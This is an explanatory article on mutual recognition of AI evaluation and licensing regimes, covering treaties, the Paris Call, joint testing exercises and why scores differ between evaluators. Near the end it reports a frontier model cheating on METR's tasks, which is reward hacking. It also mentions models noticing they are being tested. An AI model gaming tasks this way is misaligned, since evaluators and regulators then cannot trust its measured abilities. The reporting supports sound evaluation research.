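# Mutual recognition of AI evaluation and licensing regimes, and its reach to developers who have not signed

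## What mutual recognition is, and who counts as outside it

Mutual recognition means that two or more regulatory regimes accept each other's test results, certificates or permissions as satisfying their own requirements. Trade agreements of this kind date from the 1990s and mostly cover telecoms equipment, the manufacture of medicines, and electronic goods. They are meant to spare a manufacturer that has passed a test at home from paying for another in each country where it sells. Governments and laboratories are now building separate regimes for testing AI models and approving their release, and some proposals would connect these regimes through mutual recognition. The models concerned are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Laws identify them by computing power, capability or the size of the developer.

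Any such arrangement leaves out some developers, who may be based in a state that did not join or may have declined to sign themselves. Whether the arrangement gives anyone authority over these developers depends a good deal on what the members have agreed to accept from each other, and people use "mutual recognition" to mean several different things.

### Evaluations, certificates and licences

An AI evaluation is essentially a test in which evaluators give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some evaluators look for capabilities, in areas such as hacking or biology, and some for bad behaviour such as lying. Others examine the company's safety protocols instead of the model. An evaluation regime is the set of rules and bodies that determine how this testing happens, who does it,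 and what follows from the result.

Often nothing follows from an evaluation. When the UK government set up its AI safety institute in 2023, it said that the institute's evaluations would not designate any system as "safe" and that the institute would have no responsibility for release decisions, according to the legal news service Out-Law News. The institute therefore left developers free to release a model even after an alarming report.

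ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that something meets specified requirements. It defines "testing" more narrowly, as determining a characteristic by a set procedure. For example, a finding that a model answered 40 of 100 virology questions is a test result. Using that result to show that the model stayed under a legal limit of 50 is conformity assessment, and it requires someone to have chosen the limit. These definitions have some weight outside the standards world because the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* normally takes its general terms in this area from United Nations and international standards bodies.

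The vocabulary also classifies assessments by who performs them. A company that vouches for its own product makes a declaration, while an independent body issues a certification. An outside consultant who acts for the company and under its control counts as the company itself. This rule complicates AI evaluation because, NPR reports, outside evaluators face a power imbalance and potential conflicts of interest with the firms they assess. Some evaluations called third-party may not meet the definition.

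A licensing regime is a legal rule that forbids an activity without prior permission, and the permission can attach to different things. A developer licence would allow a firm to build or release models, much as a banking licence allows a firm to take deposits. A model licence would cover one model. China's rules come close to this, though strictly they attach to the service. The technology analyst Poe Zhao says in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that certain security assessments and filings may apply before launch, and that the trigger is providing a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. An evaluator licence allows a body to test or certify. The Dubai International Financial Centre has a framework for accrediting certification bodies, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*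 (2026) describes as the most explicit third-party certification architecture in its sample.

Recognising one licence does not mean recognising the others. A state that accepts a foreign laboratory as competent has not agreed to admit every model the laboratory has tested, let alone every product of the firms that built them.

### Recognition and its neighbours

*Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) describes mutual recognition as a contractual norm between governments. It moves regulatory authority from the host country, where the sale takes place, to the home country, where the product or firm comes from, subject to agreed conditions. "Recognition" means one side finds the other's system equivalent, compatible or at least acceptable. "Mutual" means both sides reallocate authority, reciprocally and at the same time. *Mutual Recognition in International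 Finance* (Verdier, 2011) gives a similar definition, in which each regulator accepts the other's regulation or supervision as an adequate substitute for its own, so that a firm from the home country can enter the host country without meeting the host's full requirements.

Mutual recognition replaces the default of national treatment, under which a host state applies its own rules to foreign products, provided it does not discriminate against them. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call mutual recognition "consensual extraterritoriality" because foreign law operates inside a state's borders with that state's agreement. Only the signing states give this consent, so a firm whose home state stayed out has not consented, either directly or through its government.

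Several other forms of cooperation superficially resemble mutual recognition. Suppose a laboratory in state X tests a new model and sends its report to the regulator in state Y.

If X and Y only share information, Y's regulator can read the report but does not have to act on it. The same is true of shared guidance. The UK AISI (now the AI Security Institute) describes best-practice guidance from an international network of such institutes that should make evaluations easier to compare, but Y may still ignore a comparable result.

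Under harmonisation, X and Y adopt the same technical rules, so the laboratory in X has run the test that Y's law demands, but Y can still insist on repeating it. Nicolaidis and Shaffer argue that common standards may be a precondition, but duplicate checks disappear only when one side accepts the other's assessment procedures.

Accreditation gives Y evidence that the laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent, but does not determine whether the model will be approved. Accreditation bodies accept one another's work through international networks, chiefly ILAC for laboratories and the IAF. These arrangements are voluntary and do not bind governments, according to an OECD working paper by Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes ILAC and the IAF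 as the infrastructure for mutual recognition of AI certificates, but adds that someone must first extend them to AI.

In an equivalence decision, Y finds that X's regime achieves the same result as its own and accepts the report on that ground. Y keeps the discretion to decide case by case and to reverse its decision, and X need not accept Y's reports in return. Under mutual recognition, X and Y have each promised in advance to accept the other's reports, so either may refuse one only for a reason the agreement allows.

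Some AI proposals distinguish mutual recognition from other forms of cooperation. *Safer together*, an essay on the network of AI safety institutes, lists mutual recognition of evaluations separately from specialisation and knowledge-sharing. *Looking ahead* (2025), an Oxford study of the EU AI Office and the UK institute, moves from sharing methods, to aligning them so that each side could recognise the other's risk measurements, to joint research on risk thresholds.

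### Whose rules the tester applies

The word "recognition" hides a larger ambiguity. A state can recognise another state's test results, or it can recognise the other state's rules.

Under an ordinary mutual recognition agreement, each side accepts the other's assessment results but keeps its own rules. Article 2 of the treaty between the EU and the United States, the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, provides for each side to accept results from the other's assessment bodies "in assessing conformity to the importing Party's requirements". EUR-Lex's *Mutual recognition agreements*, the EU's own summary of its treaties, describes all of them in these terms. An American laboratory tests an American product against European law, and the EU accepts the result. Neither side concedes that the other's rules are adequate. The preamble to the EU's AI Act takes the same approach. *Recital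 127*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, favours accepting results from foreign assessment bodies, provided that those bodies meet the Act's requirements and the EU has concluded an agreement to that effect.

Recognition of rules goes much further. It comes from the European Court of Justice's 1979 judgment in *Case 120/78*, known as *Cassis de Dijon*. Germany set a minimum alcohol content for spirits, and a French blackcurrant liqueur fell below it. The court held that Germany could not keep out a drink lawfully made and marketed in another member state unless the restriction was necessary for a purpose such as public health, fair trading, tax supervision or consumer protection. A label stating the alcohol content would have been enough to protect German drinkers. Compliance with French law was sufficient, so the liqueur did not need a French laboratory to certify it against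 German law. The European Commission warns against confusing this principle with the EU's agreements with non-member countries.

For AI, recognising test results would have very different effects from recognising rules. State X might require a test of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, while state Y requires a test of whether operators can shut the model down. If the two recognise each other's test results, a developer in X must still pass Y's shutdown test, but can take it in X. If they recognise each other's rules, a model that passed X's pathogen test can enter Y without a shutdown test. This gap is realistic. In the twenty-jurisdiction mapping, tests of what a model adds to a user's existing abilities appear only in the EU's Code of Practice and a British policy document, while tests of controllability appear only in instruments from New South Wales and India.

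Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two working cases of recognition of rules for goods, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both involve unusually integrated economies, with harmonised law where the risks seem higher. There are more than 130 agreements on test results, but their practical reach is smaller than that number suggests. In the EU–US agreement, only two of six sectors were operating by 2016, covering about a fifth of the trade the negotiators had expected. For most other agreements, hardly anyone reports whether firms use them.

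Government agreements on test results apply only where the law requires a third party to check the product before sale, which further limits their use for AI. Of the 136 provisions in the *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* sample, ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap. Where a developer may assess its own model, there is no third-party certificate for another country to accept.

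Some AI proposals combine recognition of rules with recognition of certificates without distinguishing them. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes agreements that recognise equivalent safety standards across jurisdictions, which is recognition of rules. It also proposes that systems certified in one region be allowed to operate in another if they meet a shared baseline, which is closer to harmonisation combined with recognition of certificates. These would be different treaties, and a government could reasonably sign only one of them.

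### What recognition saves

Mutual recognition can save a developer money. In a hypothetical case, four regimes each require an evaluation that costs $2m. Without recognition, the developer pays $8m. If all four accept a single evaluation in full, it pays $2m. If the other three accept the first evaluation but each require a $0.3m supplement for some local concern, it pays $2.9m.

The developer's saving depends mostly on the size of the supplement. With n regimes, an evaluation price of c and a supplement of s, the developer pays c + (n − 1)s instead of nc, and saves (n − 1)(c − s). If the supplement rises to $1.5m, the bill rises to $6.5m, a saving that hardly justifies a treaty. Recognition of rules pushes the supplement towards zero. Recognition of results may leave it high, because the laboratory still has to test against four sets of requirements. ECIPE's *How Important are Mutual Recognition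 Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* attributes the saving to exporters' use of the same local facilities for several markets. Avoiding delay also has some value. Nicolaidis and Shaffer suspect that the saving may be illusory, because the work of adapting to foreign rules has only moved from the host's regulator to the home country's, which passes the cost on to firms. Correia de Brito and colleagues report that little is known about what assessment costs with and without an agreement.

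### Two ways of not signing

"Non-signatory" can describe a state or a firm, and the two come apart in practice. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the "Paris call for AI safety and security" carries the signatures of six governments and ten companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, although their home state, the United States, did not. Google and Meta stayed out along with it. Yet executives of both Google and Meta put their names to the voluntary document on AI safety that President Trump unveiled in September 2026, so even a single firm is a signatory or a non-signatory only with respect to a particular text. (Neither text is a recognition agreement.)

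Accreditation bodies can also sign recognition arrangements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of countries, has one indicator for whether the national accreditation body has joined an IAF or ILAC arrangement and another for whether the state has an AI cooperation agreement with a foreign government. A country could satisfy the first even if its government had made no commitments to anyone about AI. In the broad sense, a "participant" is any state, institute or firm that has joined a given recognition arrangement. ISO/IEC use the word more narrowly, for those who operate under a scheme's rules but don't help write them, and call those who write the rules "members".

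A non-signatory developer is one that has not signed the relevant arrangement or code, whether or not its home state has joined. Suppose a group of states recognise one another's AI evaluations, and their agreement comes with a voluntary code for developers. Four invented firms illustrate the main possibilities.

- Developer A has its home in a participating state and has signed the code.
- Developer B also has its home in a participating state, and has refused to sign.
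- Developer C has its home in a non-participating state. It keeps its model closed, on its own servers, and sells access to customers in participating states.
- Developer D has its home in a non-participating state too. It publishes its model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone download, run and modify the model, and it sells nothing in participating states.

B, C and D are all non-signatories but have little else in common. B is subject to the law of a participating state whether or not it signs. C wants customers in a participating state, so that state can set a market-access condition, a requirement C must meet to offer its model there.

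C might benefit from an agreement it never joined. Many trade agreements on test results have no rules of origin, as Correia de Brito and colleagues note, so a product from a third country can enter on a certificate from a designated body in a member state. Under such an agreement, C could have its model tested once in a participating state and use the certificate in all the others. The EU's internal principle is narrower, since by the European Commission's account it does not cover goods that arrive directly from a third country and are not yet in free circulation.

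D has no customers to lose and needs no certificate, but its model can still run on thousands of machines in participating states because people there downloaded it.

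## Which AI regimes recognise each other today

As of December 2026, no two governments appear to accept each other's evaluations of frontier models in place of a test their own law requires. The EU has a legal route for accepting some foreign assessments, but only for products other than frontier models. Elsewhere, some governments have promised to work towards recognition, and others only share methods and findings.

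### How few duties there are to satisfy

Recognising a foreign evaluation saves a developer work only where the host state's law requires an evaluation, and such laws are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills up to 30 July 2026, in economies that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. Outside the EU, it finds no binding duty on a model developer to have a model evaluated. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it covers are in binding law, and governments gave almost none of the evaluation bodies they set up the power to act on their findings.

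Seventeen of the jurisdictions are outside the EU, including the UK, Japan, Canada, India and South Korea. With the EU, that makes eighteen regimes and 153 possible pairs. Two regimes can fully recognise each other's evaluations only if both require them, and no pair meets that condition. At most, one regime could accept the other's tests. For example, the EU could accept a test done in Japan, but Japan requires no test that it could waive in return.

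The survey leaves out the United States and China because both host frontier developers. It also omits defence and national security, and its dataset is still under revision. But the researchers recorded an absence only after completing a fixed search and showing their results to an outside expert, so they seem unlikely to have missed a statute on this scale. New statutes could still change the findings. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are also legislating.

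The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group from Chinese institutions, assesses how prepared 24 countries are for frontier AI. Most do relatively well on institutions and organisation, and worse on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30 per cent, so at most seven countries, have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The index measures readiness rather than legal duties, so it cannot confirm the finding about binding law. It does suggest a second obstacle to recognition, because a government willing to rely on another country's tests may find that the other country can run few of them.

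### The EU's route for foreign assessors

That leaves the EU as the place to look for recognition with legal force. The EU's AI Act relies on notified bodies, which are independent assessors that a member state has designated to check products against EU rules. Under Article 39, a body established in a non-EU country may do the same work if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Recital 127, in the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the Commission should actively explore international instruments for this purpose, and should pursue mutual recognition agreements in particular. Recitals explain a law but create no duties of their own, so a foreign government could not use this one to demand negotiations.

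The Article 39 route does not extend to general-purpose models. The Act defines conformity assessment as showing that a high-risk AI system meets the requirements for such systems, and Article 39 belongs to the chapter that regulates them. High-risk systems are mostly applications in sensitive areas such as recruitment, policing and medical equipment. Frontier models fall under a separate chapter, which requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to do its own evaluation. The Commission supervises, and notified bodies have no role. If a British laboratory tested whether a frontier model helps a novice make a pathogen, Article 39 would give its report no legal effect, even if the UK and the EU had an agreement. The Commission could still consider the report as evidence.

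Recognition of foreign assessment bodies also matters for only a narrow set of high-risk systems. A firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants, for example, checks its own compliance and needs no outside body. Notified bodies matter mainly for some biometric systems and for AI inside products that already need third-party checks. Medical devices are a large part of that second group. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to regulate them under their own sector's rules instead of the Act's high-risk obligations, according to the law-firm bulletin Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025).

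Nobody seems to have concluded an agreement under Article 39 yet, though the evidence is indirect. Canada is probably the best-placed partner, since its trade agreement with the EU already has a protocol under which each side accepts the other's assessments of listed goods. But Simmons & Simmons report that the memorandum on AI the two signed on 8 December 2025 provides only for exploratory talks on mutual recognition for high-risk systems. The talks were to identify the technical and administrative steps for adding these systems to the protocol and to define accreditation requirements for the assessment bodies. The memorandum is non-binding and creates no financial obligations. Negotiations of this kind tend to take years, so an agreement by the end of 2026 would be surprising.

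If such an agreement did follow, developer C could probably use it for a high-risk system, because Article 39 sets conditions for the assessment body but not for the nationality of the firm that hires it. Outsiders use many trade agreements in the same way. An assessment body in C's own country could not do the same work.

### What governments promise and what they share

The UK and Canada have promised something looser. Their cooperation goes back to May 2024, when ministers said they intended to bring their safety institutes closer together, in the *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* from ISED, Canada's innovation ministry. They renewed the partnership in October 2026, and the text, carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, includes a plan to develop "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices".

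That phrase refers to recognising practices, such as ways of protecting model weights from theft, rather than test results or permissions to release a model. This recognition has not happened yet, because the standards that would enable it do not exist. If the British institute tests a model next month, Canada has no obligation to do anything with the result.

Other parts of the partnership may have more practical effect. The two governments intend to share sensitive reports through channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (which also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand) and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. An official in Ottawa who has read a thorough British report might well decide that Canada needs no test of its own. That would be informal recognition, and it would not bind the next official. Canada has a similar understanding with France.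 ISED's *Canada – France Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* promises collaboration on the evaluation and safety of AI models.

In October 2023 the American standards agency NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a "crosswalk" between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Singapore's AI Verify. The crosswalk is a table that matches items in one framework to items in the other. A firm that has worked through one framework saves some paperwork because it can see which items of the other it has already covered. The crosswalk does not oblige either agency to accept work done under the other's framework. Both frameworks are voluntary, so neither gave firms a legal requirement to satisfy.

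The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the main forum for sharing evaluation methods. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and have since renamed it and refocused it on the science of evaluation. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* states the network's aim as building internationally recognised approaches to measuring what advanced AI can do.

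The members agree that evaluators should say what they are testing for before they design the test, report each evaluation separately, explain how they drew out the model's abilities, and give estimates of uncertainty. They also agree that others should in principle be able to repeat the work. But at their 2025 meeting in San Diego, participants could not settle how flexible a reporting template should be, what information evaluators should withhold, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

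The disagreement about withheld information looks like the hardest of these for recognition. A regulator that relies on a foreign report has to check the method, but its details may help somebody reproduce a dangerous capability. The Network has no power under its remit to certify a model or give orders to a developer, inside or outside its members' territory.

### The Paris Call

Governments and frontier developers both signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security of 9 November 2026, but official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states that day (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The latest official list, dated the next morning, is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It adds Japan,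 Sierra Leone and the UK and drops the Japanese company Sakana AI, which leaves nine states and nine companies.

The declaration stayed open to new signatures, so three governments may have joined overnight. The Dutch ministry may instead have mistakenly used the attendance list, because the nine states are exactly the host and the eight others whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to the French presidency's account in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, still counted six states and ten companies that evening, whereas Global News listed Japan among the governments that endorsed the text. Of the doubtful signatures, Britain's matters most, because few governments have as much experience of testing frontier models.

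The wording also varies. In the Dutch version and in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version omits verification, the part recognition would depend on.

Policy makers, researchers and developers commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to build on existing ones and focus on loss of control and on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, and they say the International Network has a role in making methods and results more comparable. These steps would make recognition easier later,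 but they do not yet require it. A French authority could read Norway's findings in the repository and still order the same test again without breaking any commitment.

The signatories also promise to ensure full compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Those authorities are to oversee compliance, and independent third parties are to carry out evaluations. This is the closest the declaration comes to mutual recognition. An authority could issue its own standards or recognize those written by an international standards body, an industry group or another government.

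Norway could therefore recognise a British safety standard, so that a developer that met the standard would also meet Norway's requirement. Norway would make that decision alone, so this would be an equivalence decision rather than mutual recognition. The decision would cover only the standard, not a British laboratory's finding that a particular model meets it.

The clause does not specify which authority is competent. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but the United States, their home state, did not. If the competent authority is the one at home, the two companies have promised to follow whatever standards the United States sets or recognises, but the United States has not committed under this text to set any. If it is the authority in each place where they sell, they have promised to follow French, Canadian and Norwegian standards, which would bind them there anyway once they became law. Nothing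 in the wording supports a third reading, in which any signatory's authority is competent over every developer in the world.

It is also unclear whose compliance the signatories have to ensure. Developer A, which has signed, has made a promise about its own conduct. A participating government might read the clause as requiring it to make every developer in its territory comply, including B, which refused to sign. The principle at the start of this part would support that reading, since it assigns responsibility to all actors in the AI ecosystem according to their role. But the government would still have to pass a law or use an existing one, and B's duty would come from that law. The clause gives the government no new power over C or D.

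**Developers' and governments' own undertakings.** These undertakings vary considerably in strength. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to supporting independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. They promise mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. Even if D signed, that phrase would not cover copies of its weights that other people had downloaded. On open-weight models, developers only acknowledge the risk that users will remove safeguards, and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open development. Governments recognise that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

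All sides commit to sharing information about incidents and to early-warning systems, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but are not creating a new body.

Global News describes the declaration as non-binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told the broadcaster that he had nothing against its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. The French safety group CeSIA also thinks the declaration lacks means of enforcement, Stanciuc reports. Both criticisms concern the firms that signed. Under the declaration, firms that did not sign face no penalty or loss of market access, and they have an open invitation to join.

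The United States, China and the EU are not among the signatories, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The list of participants included no official EU representative, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. France, Finland and the Netherlands are EU members, but they cannot stand in for the EU, because recital 127 requires an agreement concluded by the Union itself. The EU's regime is the only one in the twenty-jurisdiction survey with a binding evaluation duty.

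### Before and after Paris

The preamble to the Paris Call cites the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" as groundwork, alongside the G7's Hiroshima process and the company commitments from the Seoul summit. The earlier call dates from the UN General Assembly on 21 September 2026, seven weeks before the Paris Call. According to the UK–Canada partnership text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed it three days after his AI minister had convened like-minded governments to discuss AI safety. The Paris signatories did not explicitly adopt any duty from it, so it has had little visible effect on recognition.

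Britain wants to make the next attempt through the G20, whose presidency it holds in 2027. On 1 December 2026, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. One would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

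That offer could lead to one-way recognition. Governments without laboratories of their own might rely on British evaluations because they have no alternative, and Britain would have no foreign evaluations to accept in exchange. Unlike the Paris group, the G20 includes both the United States and China. A compact that both accepted would cover the home states of most frontier developers and leave far fewer firms in the position of C or D. The compact is still a proposal, and Britain has not said whether members would have to accept one another's results.

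The table sorts these arrangements by what each side has agreed to recognise, which for most of them is nothing yet.

| Arrangement | Parties | Object recognised | Legal force | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 39 | EU and any country that concludes an agreement with it | Foreign bodies' assessments of high-risk systems against EU rules; general-purpose models excluded | Binding law, unusable without an agreement | Assessment bodies from countries without an agreement cannot qualify; foreign firms could use those that do |
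| Canada–EU memorandum, December 2025 | Canada, EU | None yet; exploratory talks on assessments of high-risk systems | Non-binding | No duties |
| UK–Canada partnership, October 2026 | UK, Canada | None yet; future standards to enable recognition of security practices | Political promise | No duties |
| Canada–France declaration | Canada, France | None; collaboration on evaluation | Political promise | No duties |
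| US–Singapore crosswalk, 2023 | NIST and Singapore's media development authority | None; correspondences between two frameworks | Voluntary guidance | Any firm may use it |
| International Network | Nine countries and the EU | None; shared evaluation methods | Technical forum without regulatory power | No duties; anyone may follow the published methods |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Canada among the signatories | None that the Paris signatories took over | Political call | No known duties |
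| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies on the latest official list | Safety standards, as each national authority chooses | Non-binding | Open to new signatories; no penalty for staying out |
| Manchester Compact | UK proposal to the G20 | Undecided | Proposal | Undecided |

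## Whether one regime's evaluation can replace another's

Suppose Norway decided to accept British evaluations of frontier models in place of its own. Norwegian officials would then be assuming that a pass in London means what a pass in Oslo would have meant. That is true only under certain conditions:

- Both evaluators test the same version of the model, with the same safeguards on or off.
- Both have the same access, for instance to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.
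- Both put comparable effort into elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do by improving its prompts, tools and settings.
- Both score the answers by the same rule.
- Both compare the score with the same threshold.
- Each evaluator is competent, and independent of the developer.

Governments are probably least willing to share a threshold, but a common threshold is also the easiest condition to do without. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) treats safety thresholds for frontier models as a matter for like-minded states, because they reflect a group's values and appetite for risk. *Looking ahead* lists separate thresholds, fitted to domestic priorities, among the options for the EU and the UK. If a British report gives a score of 45, Norway can compare it with a Norwegian limit of 40 even though the British limit is 50. Norway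 can't do this only if the report gives a "pass" without the score. The other conditions affect the score itself, and Norway can't correct for them afterwards.

### Three joint tests

Most of the evidence on whether institutes' scores agree comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Between late 2024 and mid-2025 its members ran three joint testing exercises, mainly to compare their methods.

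In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B on the same public question sets. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model first scored 89.9 per cent on school maths problems in Singapore, against 94.8 in Britain and 96.4 in the United States. All three institutes had given it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. After sharing their code and logs, they traced the gap to differences in answer-length limits and in the software that extracts the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's score rose to 96.2 after they aligned these.

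The fault was discovered because three institutes had run the same test. If Britain and the United States had accepted Singapore's first score, probably nobody would have looked for it.

On a reading-comprehension set that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately varied their prompts. The British institute gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore's added four examples and got 77.5. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving its instructions, and got 82.7. If a law had set a limit of 80 on this test, then without any institute making a mistake, one would have put the model over the limit and two under it.

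*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The prompts dealt with privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. A third model acted as judge, marking each answer acceptable or unacceptable, and people who knew the language then marked the answers again. The judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help anyway, and the judge marked the answer acceptable. An institute that relied on the judge alone would therefore tend to rate a model as safer than an institute that also used human reviewers would.

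Some disagreement came from differences in law rather than technique. The Canadian institute scored the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, by which T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright since 2016. This invalidated a prompt meant to test whether the model would help someone infringe copyright. Shared software cannot remove such differences, because local law is part of the scoring rule.

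The International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned readers in its summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), not to take the results as showing that a system was unsafe or that it was fit for release. A government that recognised such results as a ground for approving a model would be drawing the second of these conclusions.

The third exercise moved from chat to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two strands of it. One strand tested whether two models would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two other models judged them. One judge disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The humans also disagreed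 with each other over what counted as harm, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. The tasks and models had changed since the second exercise, so the rise in disagreement is only suggestive.

The other strand is the best evidence that method can matter less than the pilot implied. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two sets of hacking challenges, varying one setting at a time. Changing the prompt, removing individual tools or doubling the amount of text the model could use had no significant effect. Temperature, a setting that controls randomness, affected one model but not the other.

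The choice of test mattered most. With a budget of about 125,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), one model solved over half of the easier set. Both models barely reached 5 per cent on the harder set, even with a slightly larger budget. Two regimes that both require "a hacking test" could therefore get very different scores even if their laboratories worked identically.

How a regime counts repeated attempts would also matter a great deal. Each model tried each challenge ten times. One model solved 45 of the 79 challenges in the easier set on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39. A regime that tests whether a model can ever solve a challenge would count all of these as successes, while one that measures typical performance would give only partial credit.

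### What the common guidance settles

The Network (NAAIMES) published its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), in July. Under the guidance, evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders when they compare models, but they have more freedom in how they get the answers. They should hold the prompt constant to learn how well it works, but may fit it to the model to learn the most that model can do. The British and American teams in the pilot could both have followed this advice and still ended up nine points apart on reading comprehension.

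The guidance mostly asks for disclosure on several other conditions. Evaluators should record whether safeguards were on, how they tried to bypass them, and which company served the model, because two providers can offer the same model with materially different abilities. They should also tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, and check transcripts for cheating and for signs that the model has noticed it is being tested. A foreign regulator can use this record to see why two scores differ, but not to decide which score to use.

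Under the guidance, evaluators should compare their early results with the developer's own scores or other published ones, because a faulty installation can make a model look weaker than it is. This is sensible, but when no one else has tested a new model, the evaluator has to check its work against figures from the firm whose model it is evaluating.

The larger limitation is that the guidance covers only automated tests, largely of capability. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, a model's propensity to misbehave, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. Most of the dangers governments worry about fall in these areas. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the next round will pay particular attention to agents, so some of these gaps may be filled.

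### One model, several results

The joint exercises mostly used models well behind the frontier. With the strongest models, differences in method can be much larger.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated on the tasks. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding them raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

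The model, the evaluator and the test runs were the same in all three cases. If a law required extra safeguards above 24 hours, Sol would fall below the limit under METR's usual rule and above it under either alternative. None of these rules is absurd. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest engineering work should count cheating as failure, but someone who worries about what the model might do to reach a goal may see a successful cheat as evidence of ability.

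METR considers none of the three figures robust, partly because, as The Decoder reports, only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR nonetheless judged that Sol was not far above the existing state of the art, relying partly on scores OpenAI had shared. A second evaluator might not have been able to repeat the work. According to R&D World, METR had access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. An evaluator that saw only the final answers would probably have caught less of the cheating and reported a longer horizon.

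Elicitation made a similar difference to OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9 per cent with another, called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. Testing cost about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter and $26,000 with the standard harness.

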